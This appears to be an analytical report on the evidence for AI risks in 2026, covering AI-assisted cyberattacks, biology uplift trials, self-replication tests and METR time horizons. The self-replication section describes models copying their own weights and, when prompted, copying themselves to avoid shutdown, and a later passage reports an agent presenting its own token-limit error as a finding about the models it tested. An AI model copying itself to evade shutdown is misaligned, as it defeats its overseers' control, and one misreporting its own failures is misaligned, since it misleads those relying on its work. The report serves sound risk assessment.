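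Outsiders have partly corroborated one of the new cases. Anthropic described a Russian-speaking group, GTG-20006, that used Claude at every stage of a campaign against more than 20 organisations, many of them Ukrainian. The group reached some targets through hotel Wi-Fi. Six weeks earlier, Microsoft (2026) had published an investigation of the hotel attacks, and the security firm ReliaQuest had reported part of the same activity before that. Microsoft attributed the attacks to a branch of Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and UK governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Technical details in the Microsoft and Anthropic reports also overlap, as Microsoft found malware posing as a "Cloud Sync Service" and Anthropic's list of the group's malware includes "CloudSyncSvc".

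Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help, so the two accounts aren't fully independent. It observed the group using AI to support "a significant portion" of the operations, but gave no percentage. One clue was the style of the comments in a piece of malicious code, which suggested that a model might have helped write it. The evidence that the attacks happened, and that Russia was behind them, is therefore stronger than the evidence about how much of the work AI did.

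A single well-documented case proves that something is possible but can't show how common it is. Anthropic said that its examples "aren't typical misuse" and that it had picked the most notable and novel. As Martin points out, it gave no overall figures for misuse. It can also report only misuse that involves its own models and that it detects. The attackers in these cases used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, which may reflect better safeguards, limited access or misuse that it missed.

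Anthropic has also published a broader study of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them, about 560 accounts, had used AI to make tools for attacks. This is more informative than a few chosen cases, but it is a percentage of the accounts Anthropic caught. Using it to claim that "two-thirds of cyberattacks use AI" would be as unfounded as the claim in the MIT Sloan paper. To estimate the share of attacks that use AI, firms that investigate break-ins would have to look for signs of AI in every case they handle and count the cases where they find none.

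Case reports provide even weaker evidence of what the attackers would have achieved without AI. Anthropic tried to measure uplift in its September report, but did not compare the attacks with similar ones made without AI. Midnight Blizzard was a capable spying group long before it used Claude, and Microsoft noted that one of the techniques in the hotel campaign was not fundamentally new. The group's success is therefore poor evidence that AI was decisive.

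The case of GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist, is more suggestive. Apparently working alone, this person gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 organisations, using Claude for much of the technical work. Anthropic argues that campaigns like this would previously have needed a team. That is plausible, but Anthropic didn't establish what the hacktivist could do unaided, and it acknowledged that several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step. Investigators could learn more by comparing the number of targets, speed and success rate of groups they already follow before and after those groups began using AI. Even then, any improvement might be due to skill or staff a group gained in the meantime.

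## Trials with people: does AI help novices with dangerous biology?

Reports of real attacks rarely show what the attackers would have achieved without AI. Researchers who study biological weapons try to find this out with uplift trials, which compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. AI companies have based some of their most cautious decisions partly on these trials, although few of the trials took place in a laboratory.

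### How an uplift trial works

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, an American nonprofit, ran the largest public laboratory trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in February 2026.

An independent statistician randomly assigned 153 novices, 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. If the volunteers had chosen their own group, the keener or more skilled ones might have picked AI, making the models look more helpful than they were. The internet-only group, or control group, was needed because a lot of biology is already online, so someone who succeeded with a model might also have succeeded with a search engine. Active Site blocked AI tools on the control group's devices, including the AI summaries that search engines show.

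No ethical trial can ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus, so Active Site used five tasks that resemble stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. It chose harmless materials and kept the tasks separate so they never formed a complete process. This kept the trial safe but made it less realistic, since a real attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and link the stages together.

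The scorers didn't know which group a sample came from. Two couriers who took no part in the scoring collected the samples under code names and mixed those from different groups together. The volunteers did know whether they had AI, because there is no placebo for a chatbot. Active Site registered its main measure of success before the trial began, so it couldn't try many measures afterwards and report the most striking one. It did lower one success threshold fivefold after the trial ended, but before the analysts learned who was in which group.

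### Why rare success makes a result imprecise

Researchers often report an uplift ratio, which is the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means success was twice as common with it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that "uplift" on its own most commonly refers to any change in people's capability or performance that results from access to AI. Researchers can therefore claim uplift without reporting a ratio.

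The ratio becomes very imprecise when few people succeed. In Active Site's trial, 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of three tasks, and so did 5 of the 76 without it:

(4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) = 5.2% ÷ 6.6% = 0.79

The point estimate is that AI made success 21% less likely. But if two more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio of success rates would have been 1.18, and AI would have seemed to help. The 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half.

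The precision of the ratio depends more on the number of successes than on the number of volunteers. If *a* of *n* people succeed in one group and *b* of *m* in the other, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is roughly √(1/*a* − 1/*n* + 1/*b* − 1/*m*). When *a* and *b* are small, 1/*a* and 1/*b* make up most of the sum. For the main sequence, the standard error is 0.65. Among the same 153 people, 53 with AI and 42 without it succeeded at growing cells, one of the three tasks. The standard error for that task is only 0.13, and the ratio of 1.25 has an interval of about 0.97 to 1.60.

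Some studies report an odds ratio instead, which readers can mistake for an uplift ratio. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 20% of people succeed without AI and 54% succeed with it, success is 2.7 times as common with AI, but the odds rise from 0.25 to 1.17, which gives an odds ratio of 4.7. An odds ratio above 1 is always larger than the matching uplift ratio, and the gap widens as success becomes more common.

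### From "no significant effect" to "cannot rule out"

RAND, an American research organisation, and OpenAI published early controlled trials in the first weeks of 2024. RAND asked 15 teams to plan a hypothetical biological attack, some with a language model and the internet and others with the internet alone. The viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the published trials, gives a P value of 0.64. Some teams struggled with the models' refusals, so the result reflects those refusals as well as the models' ability.

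OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. It found at most a mild improvement in accuracy, which was not statistically significant, according to the review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. The biologists' average score rose by 0.88 on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither trial ruled out an effect, and both tested models that are now several generations old.

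In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models had, mainly to prevent help with weapons of mass destruction. According to Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, one reason for the safeguards was a trial in which people drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The comparison of published trials lists uplift ratios of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, but no significance test for them. These are ratios of grades for written plans, not of numbers of people able to make a weapon. Zhang and colleagues also criticize earlier uplift studies as extremely small, some with 8 to 10 participants.

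Anthropic said that it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed its danger threshold, which is a much weaker claim than saying that it had. Suppose that a threefold uplift would be dangerous. To show that a model provides at least a threefold uplift, a developer needs a confidence interval that lies entirely above 3, and to rule it out, one that lies entirely below 3. If the interval runs from 1 to 6, the developer can do neither.

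If a developer cannot rule out that its model gives novices dangerous help, it is sensible to add safeguards, because unnecessary filters do far less harm than a missed danger. But "we cannot rule it out" is a weak claim about the model, because it is easier to make when the evidence is worse. A trial with three volunteers could rule out almost nothing. An outside trial that finds no significant effect does not contradict the claim either. A critic would have to show that the largest plausible effect is below the dangerous level, which is possible only if the developer has said what that level is.

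Evidence from laboratories was even thinner in 2025. The same comparison lists an Anthropic trial of eight people that found no evidence of uplift. In a Los Alamos National Laboratory pilot with five people in each group, the AI group did somewhat better. With groups that small, the difference would be significant under Fisher's exact test only if it were at least as large as four successes against none.

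### Written and computer-based tests

The models' scores on written tests gave much clearer grounds for concern. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about solving practical problems in virology experiments and excludes explicitly hazardous material. According to Chan and colleagues, the leading model in the original study, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1%. The model outperformed 94% of the experts.

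Both scores look low partly because the marking is strict. Zhang and colleagues report that each question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and that an answer counts only if it selects all the true ones and no others. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look things up, but could not consult colleagues or AI. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, reports that the full test has 279 questions. With that many questions, chance would move the model's score by about six percentage points either way. The experts' average is less certain because each expert answered only some of the questions, but a gap of nearly 22 points is hard to attribute to luck.

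The Virology Capabilities Test compares a model with experts, so it can't show whether a novice would know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom worked at the data company Scale AI or the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, tested this by giving 57 novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People in the AI group could switch between several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

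The headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The interval is well above 1, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio, since the paper describes the interval that way. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so correct answers were about three and a half times as common with AI. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, so the AI users also beat the experts, who averaged 22.2% in this study.

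The novices who could use models often did worse than the models did alone. On a molecular biology test, these novices scored 25.3%, while the best model scored 49.2% by itself. Zhang and colleagues think some novices relied too little on model answers that were better than their own.

AI made no clear difference on one of the eight task sets, a long virology problem on which the control group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed the models' main advantage, finding the right source. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions. The result suggests that measured uplift depends heavily on what the control group already has, so a trial that gives its control group poor sources will make any model look more dangerous.

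The study was also less rigorous than its precise interval suggests. Ten participants did the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 did the programming tasks, usually one each, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI. Having the same people work under both conditions controls for differences in ability, but the results on six of the eight task sets seem to come from only ten people.

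Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of having trouble with safeguards, and conclude that current safeguards hardly hinder misuse. The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. Participants who didn't mention a problem may still have met one, and benchmark questions are a poor substitute for the openly dangerous requests that filters are meant to stop.

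AISI found an effect of similar size in its own study. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that non-experts who used leading models to write a protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI graded protocols out of ten, where a score below five meant that something essential was missing, and tried some of them in a laboratory to check the grades. The report gives neither the sample size nor the success rates, so readers can't convert the odds ratio into an uplift ratio. The uplift ratio would be 2.7 if a fifth of the control group succeeded, but only about 1.6 if half did.

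AISI also reported that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", which involve handling physical samples, with a model's help. It published no figures for this and didn't say how many would have succeeded without a model. It added that people who used the model more were more likely to succeed, but that may be because determined people both ask more questions and work harder. In Active Site's trial, heavier use did not significantly predict success at growing cells. Transformer's headline, *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, was stronger than AISI's own conclusion that "some of the barriers" keeping risky research to specialists were eroding.

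### Active Site's laboratory trial

Active Site recruited people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training and a four-hour course on using AI, but no instruction in laboratory methods. Active Site told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

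The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. At the start these included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end. Because participants could combine models, the trial measured the benefit of having AI rather than the danger of any one product.

The main result, worked through above, was four completions with AI and five without (P = 0.76). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was significant. The closest to significance was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended almost every session, that gap was significant, at 80% against 63% (P = 0.025). But Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons,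 which makes a single P value of 0.025 weaker evidence.

People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Active Site divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. Hong and colleagues also combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. The estimated uplift ratio for a typical task of this kind was 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that AI helped at least a little. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but the pattern across the steps suggests a modest benefit.

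Far fewer people completed the sequence than expected. Active Site had designed the trial assuming that 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group would do so. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with outstanding records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Hong and colleagues cite forecasts from this survey of 12% for the control group and 27% for the AI group. The forecasters overestimated both how many novices would succeed and how much AI would help them.

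With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, Active Site would have needed about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as it had. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent virologists, but only weak evidence that they made no difference. One of its authors, writing for METR (2026), reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat, which seems about right.

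The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, provided some of Hong and colleagues' funding and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The funders had no authority over the design, and advance registration, blind scoring and public analysis code left little room for them to influence the results.

Anthropic's 2025 trial graded plans, while Active Site counted successful experiments, so Active Site's result doesn't refute Anthropic's. Anthropic's ratio of 2.53 would also fit within Active Site's interval for the main sequence.

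### Why the laboratory results are weaker

Comparisons of these studies often put an odds ratio from one next to an uplift ratio from another. The table gives all the results as odds ratios, with Active Site's figures converted using an approximate formula.

| Task | Participants | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight sets of computer-based tasks | 57 | 4.2 | 2.6 to 6.9 |
| Writing a protocol for recovering a virus | Not stated | 4.7 | 2.8 to 7.9 |
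| Growing cells in a laboratory | 153 | 1.8 | 0.9 to 3.5 |
| Completing the laboratory sequence | 153 | 0.8 | 0.2 to 3.0 |

The laboratory estimates are clearly lower than those for written work, but their intervals overlap slightly, so the true gap could be smaller than the difference between the headline figures.

The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people gain by doing something rather than reading about it. A model can describe how healthy cells look, but a beginner still has to recognise them. Both groups in Active Site's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues, citing a 2025 critique of companies' biology tests by Ho and Berg of Epoch AI, argue that such tests cover facts and short computer exercises but not the manual skill needed to carry out a protocol. On this view, a high score is evidence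 of a model's knowledge, and developers are mistaken when they treat it as a measure of how close someone is to making a weapon.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the experts who find this reassuring are mistaken, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection. Active Site's data partly support this argument. More than half of the 76 people in the control group learned to grow cells without a teacher or AI, although biologists had expected this to depend on skills passed on in person. But only five of the 76 completed the whole sequence, and they didn't have to find materials or equip a laboratory.

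A reanalysis of the trial found that bad advice from the models also contributed to the poor results. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports SecureBio and RAND's analysis of the volunteers' chat transcripts and notebooks. They looked at whether volunteers chose the right materials for one of the tasks, a step that required no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, so clumsy laboratory work seemed to be the main obstacle.

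Many of the 56, however, had asked for both right and wrong items. According to the notebooks, 27 people in the AI group used the wrong materials in their final attempt, and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded. Counting only them, the success rate for the hands-on part rises from 21% (12 of 56) to as much as 41% (12 of 29). Some who chose wrongly might have failed the hands-on part anyway, and those who chose well may already have been more capable. Still, better advice would have removed at least one common cause of failure.

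The volunteers may also have used the models badly. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a photograph, although the models could have examined pictures of a failing experiment. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to think AI was less useful, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

According to Chan and colleagues, researchers at RAND take a more alarming view of the evidence, arguing that existing assessments understate the risk and that experts exaggerate the tacit-knowledge barrier. The RAND researchers also found that leading models could accurately guide a user through recovering a live human virus. This is evidence about the quality of the instructions, but the researchers did not run a trial in which novices followed them. Active Site's results suggest that many would have gone wrong.

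The sources on the more worried side also overlap. SecureBio scientists helped create the Virology Capabilities Test, co-wrote the study of 57 novices, took part in the reanalysis and wrote the essay on tacit knowledge. They may well be right, and they know the subject better than most of their critics, but these four works count as fewer than four independent confirmations.

### Evidence on the models of 2026

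Active Site finished its trial in August 2025 and published it six months later. According to METR, developers launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the volunteers, and that they handle badly written questions much better. These improvements would address the problems that seem to have held novices back, so a repeat of the trial might well find a larger effect, but no one has run one yet.

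A RAND study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many written test questions are no longer informative. Harder questions still distinguish between models, and recent gains are concentrated on the ones the researchers expect to matter most for real-world risk.

Developers and governments have responded with more realistic tests, but mostly of models working alone. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks in interpreting raw data from routine experiments, including the ambiguous results that tests based on published papers tend to miss. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes OpenAI's exploratory tests of its November model. In one, the model predicts the outcomes of unpublished experiments, and in another it carries out a simulated laboratory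 workflow. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) examines whether models can recreate specialised biology software whose makers have kept some details private. Novices often did worse with a model than the model did alone, so scores on such tests may overstate what a novice would achieve with a model's help.

Very few trials with people have tested 2026 models. Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview did, but the biologists in it wrote protocols without carrying them out. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of a 2026 model.

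No one appears to have published a laboratory trial with experts either. Experts could ask better questions than novices and would be more likely to spot a model's mistakes. They are also closer to being able to cause harm, so a small uplift might matter more. METR's author expects such trials to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define when the task is new research rather than an established procedure.

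## Tests of autonomy: copying itself and working for days alone

Claims about autonomy concern what a model can do on its own, whereas the biology trials measure what people can do with a model's help. The most alarming claim is that models can copy themselves, and the most quoted is that they can finish jobs that would take a skilled person more than a day.

### The "red line" claim

A model that could spread copies of itself to new machines would be hard to shut down. In December 2024, four computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had copied itself in 5 of 10 trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in 9 of 10. Both models were weaker than OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had rated as low risk. The researchers warned that self-copying could end in "an uncontrolled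 population of AIs".

Each system was told to copy itself onto the computer it was already running on. The model's parameters, or weights, and its scaffold's code were in the folder where it started. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end. This took some planning and occasionally more than 30 steps. In three of its trials, Llama never found a workable plan, for instance because it overlooked that the copy would need its own running language model. In another failed trial, a system shut down its own model by mistake.

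Ten trials are enough to show that both models could do this task, since the 95% intervals for their success rates begin at 19% and 56%. But the trials provide no evidence about whether a model could succeed if it first had to find a computer and obtain its own weights, because the researchers supplied both.

Four months later, AISI published a test that also covered those steps. In *RepliBench* (2025), Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues split self-replication into four parts and wrote 86 tasks to test them. They concluded that the five leading models they tested did not yet pose a credible threat.

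| What a model needs | Fudan's test | What AISI found |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Researchers supplied it | Models could rent cloud servers but struggled with identity checks |
| Its own weights | Already in the folder | Models could take them if security was simple |
| A working copy | Tested | Models could write programs that spread themselves |
| Persistence | The copy had to be running when the trial ended | Models struggled to set up copies that would last |

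The two groups' results are compatible. They reached opposite headline conclusions because Fudan tested almost nothing but the third part, and AISI's models mostly failed on the first and fourth.

Pan and colleagues used open-weight models because a closed model runs on its developer's servers, so a copy of the surrounding code would still depend on those servers. To copy itself, a closed model would first have to steal its own weights, a barrier that hardly exists for an open-weight model.

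AISI's scoring was fairly generous to the models because it counted success in any of ten attempts. In 15 of 20 groups of tasks, the best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of solving a task at least once in ten attempts. That fell to 9 of 20 when AISI used only the hardest versions. A model that succeeds in 6.7% of attempts has an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.933^10 ≈ 0.5), but a model trying to spread in secret might not get ten attempts at each step.

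The Fudan group's follow-up paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), argues that earlier work tested only the component skills, whereas its own test ran the whole process from start to finish. This is a reasonable objection to tests like AISI's, because a model that passes every component test may still fail to put the parts together. But the Fudan test was complete only under the group's own definition of self-replication, which left out the parts that were hardest for the models AISI tested.

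The claim that models could copy themselves to avoid being shut down was weaker. In that experiment, the researchers added code that detected the shutdown and instructed the system to copy itself first. Because the system was following an instruction, the experiment is evidence about what a malicious person could arrange, not about whether a model would resist shutdown on its own.

A more worrying result got much less attention. In early trials, compressed versions of the models copied themselves from one computer to another over a local network, using mid-range hardware. Pan and colleagues mention these trials only in a note on safety and give no success rate.

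### What had changed by 2026

Models have improved at the parts of self-replication that stopped them in early 2025. AISI's December 2025 trends report put the best models' success rate on its self-replication tasks at about 60%, up from about 5% two years before, although AISI still thought success in the real world unlikely. In the accidental break-ins of 2026, models got into poorly protected systems without help. Now that an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, is about as good at cyber attack as Mythos Preview, a strong model can copy itself without having to steal its weights.

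A model that breaks into a server still needs enough computing power to run there. For its main trials, Fudan used eight high-end processors to run two uncompressed copies of models with about 70 billion parameters, and a larger model would need more. The owner of such expensive hardware would probably notice someone else using it. Staying hidden is also difficult, and in Irregular's tests GPT-6 Astra was hardly better at it than its predecessor. Obtaining and keeping enough computing power is therefore now a bigger obstacle to self-replication than copying. Fudan's trials did not test whether a model could do either.

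### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how much work a model can do without help. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, an average that limits the effect of one very slow person. A model then attempts each task six times. Staff look for runs in which it cheated or ran out of tokens, and METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length.

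The curve is logistic, which means that the logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line as the logarithm of the length rises:

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the task's length in hours. Suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

- At one hour, the odds are 4 to 1, and their logarithm is 1.39.
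- At sixteen hours, the odds are 1 to 4, and their logarithm is −1.39.
- Sixteen hours is four doublings of one hour, so the logarithm falls by 2.77 ÷ 4 = 0.69 per doubling.
- It reaches zero, where success and failure are equally likely, after two doublings. The model's time horizon is four hours.

METR also publishes a horizon for 80% success, which in this example is one hour. A real curve doesn't pass through every point, because METR fits it to the results of many tasks.

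A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about four hours. Models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

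### The figures for November 2026

By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, warned against taking the number literally, because the task set contained few very long tasks and METR had often guessed how long those would take a person. In May, METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

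METR then built a harder set of tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, horizons would grow about tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10).

The best models had a horizon of about one hour in March 2025. Growth from 1 hour to 27 hours in 20 months is 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months, somewhat slower than one every 3.6 months. The comparison is rough because the endpoints come from different sets of tasks, but it shows that the doubling time isn't known to a tenth of a month.

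### Do other groups find the same trend?

Other groups have applied METR's method to their own tasks. AISI timed experts on cyber tasks and estimated in late 2025 that horizons were doubling about every eight months. By early 2026 it had shortened the estimate to less than five months. Lyptus Research, which also studied offensive cyber skills, found a doubling time of almost ten months since 2019 and a little under six months for models released since 2024. Both groups found exponential growth that had recently sped up, though it was slower than METR's latest figure.

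Several measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* support the claim that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, and some of them don't depend on timing how long people take to do a task. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much outside programming and mathematics, where models are easiest to train because a computer can check the answers.

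This agreement makes it unlikely that the trend results only from METR's choice of tasks. It is weaker evidence about the length of the horizons. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizon lengths, and expects horizons for all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. AISI and Lyptus also used METR's method, so any fault in it would affect their results too.

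### Criticisms of the method

One possible fault is that METR treats each human time as exact, although some come from very few people and others are guesses. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. If METR's human times were all too long or too short by as much as individual people typically differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3, so 27 hours would become 12 or 62.

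The doubling time still holds because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change how fast the horizons grow. An error that increased with task length would change it. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR introduced such an error by using more skilled people for the harder tasks, and asked METR for the data to check.

METR also leaves out people's failed attempts. If slower people tend to give up on hard tasks, averaging only the successful times makes those tasks look shorter than they are. Including the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, so this omission may have led METR to understate what models can do.

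The choice of tasks seems to matter more. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, a change of 21%. METR used the same method on both sets. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 hardly changed.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether the time a task takes humans is a good measure of its difficulty for AI. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian estimated how hard tasks of each length were for the models, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with length. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in measured horizons in the years when models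 were crossing that range may be an artefact. Outside that range, the relationship is close to METR's straight line, so the criticism has less force for today's horizons.

The most common objection is that the tasks don't resemble real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says engineers and businesspeople share METR's chart as a sign that AI will soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. METR largely agrees that the chart can't support that conclusion. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. It compares a model with a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, rather than with an experienced employee. It also reports that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

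Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap using data OpenAI and Google released on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, estimates on METR's scale were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for the same model and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also compares a September estimate of 26.7 hours with OpenAI's internal figure, which works out to about 12 minutes.

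These comparisons exaggerate METR's error. Naam converted scores on Epoch AI's general index into time horizons instead of using METR's measurements. The 26.7 hours appears to be for 80% success, whereas METR measured about 27 hours two months later for 50% success, an easier standard. Part of the gap therefore comes from the conversion.

Impossible requests could account for more of it, an objection that Naam also discusses. Suppose that 15% of the requests at a company fail whatever their length, because they are badly worded or nobody could carry them out. To succeed 80% of the time overall, a model would need to complete 94% of the rest (0.80 ÷ 0.85). The invented model above, with a four-hour horizon, reaches 94% only on tasks of 15 minutes or less. Its 80% horizon would therefore fall from an hour to 15 minutes with no change in its ability. But that is a reduction by a factor of four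 rather than 33, and Naam is probably right that everyday work is much harder for models than METR's tasks.

### Why no model met Epoch AI's standard

Three days before METR published its November figures, Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reported on six models that had attempted tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Staff marked the results by hand against a rubric, a list of things that good work must get right. No model met the standard for an employee on any task. On average, GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the standard and Claude Fable 5.2 met 82%. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch AI expects of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre.

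*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives examples from an earlier round in October of what the missing marks can mean. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Most of the experiment may have been sound, but anyone who relied on that finding would have been misled. Claude Fable 5.1, asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style, included too much information for the graphic to be clear.

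The two organisations' results are compatible because they count success differently. METR's headline figure is for tasks that a program can check, and a model needs to pass only half the time. Epoch AI asked whether it could use the work without corrections. If a job has ten requirements and a model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all ten only 14% of the time (0.82^10 ≈ 0.14). At 65%, the figure is about 1%. Real mistakes aren't independent, but the example shows how a model can do most of a job well and almost never produce work that an employer would accept unchanged.

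The kind of work also differs. The models Epoch AI tested did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. METR found the same pattern when it tested judgement directly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The two organisations therefore largely agree on similar work, but Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

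"None on any task" is also less damning than it sounds. Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and that step is now partly automated. If Epoch AI removes every task that models master, only tasks they fail will remain. Its staff were also marking work that might replace their own. The result would be more convincing if an outside marker didn't know whether a person or a model had produced each piece.

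### A browser built by agents

Some companies offer a finished product as evidence instead of test results. In January 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, announced that hundreds of agents had spent close to a week building a web browser from scratch. Its post *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, 2026) says the agents wrote more than a million lines of code. A task of that size would be far beyond any time horizon METR had measured.

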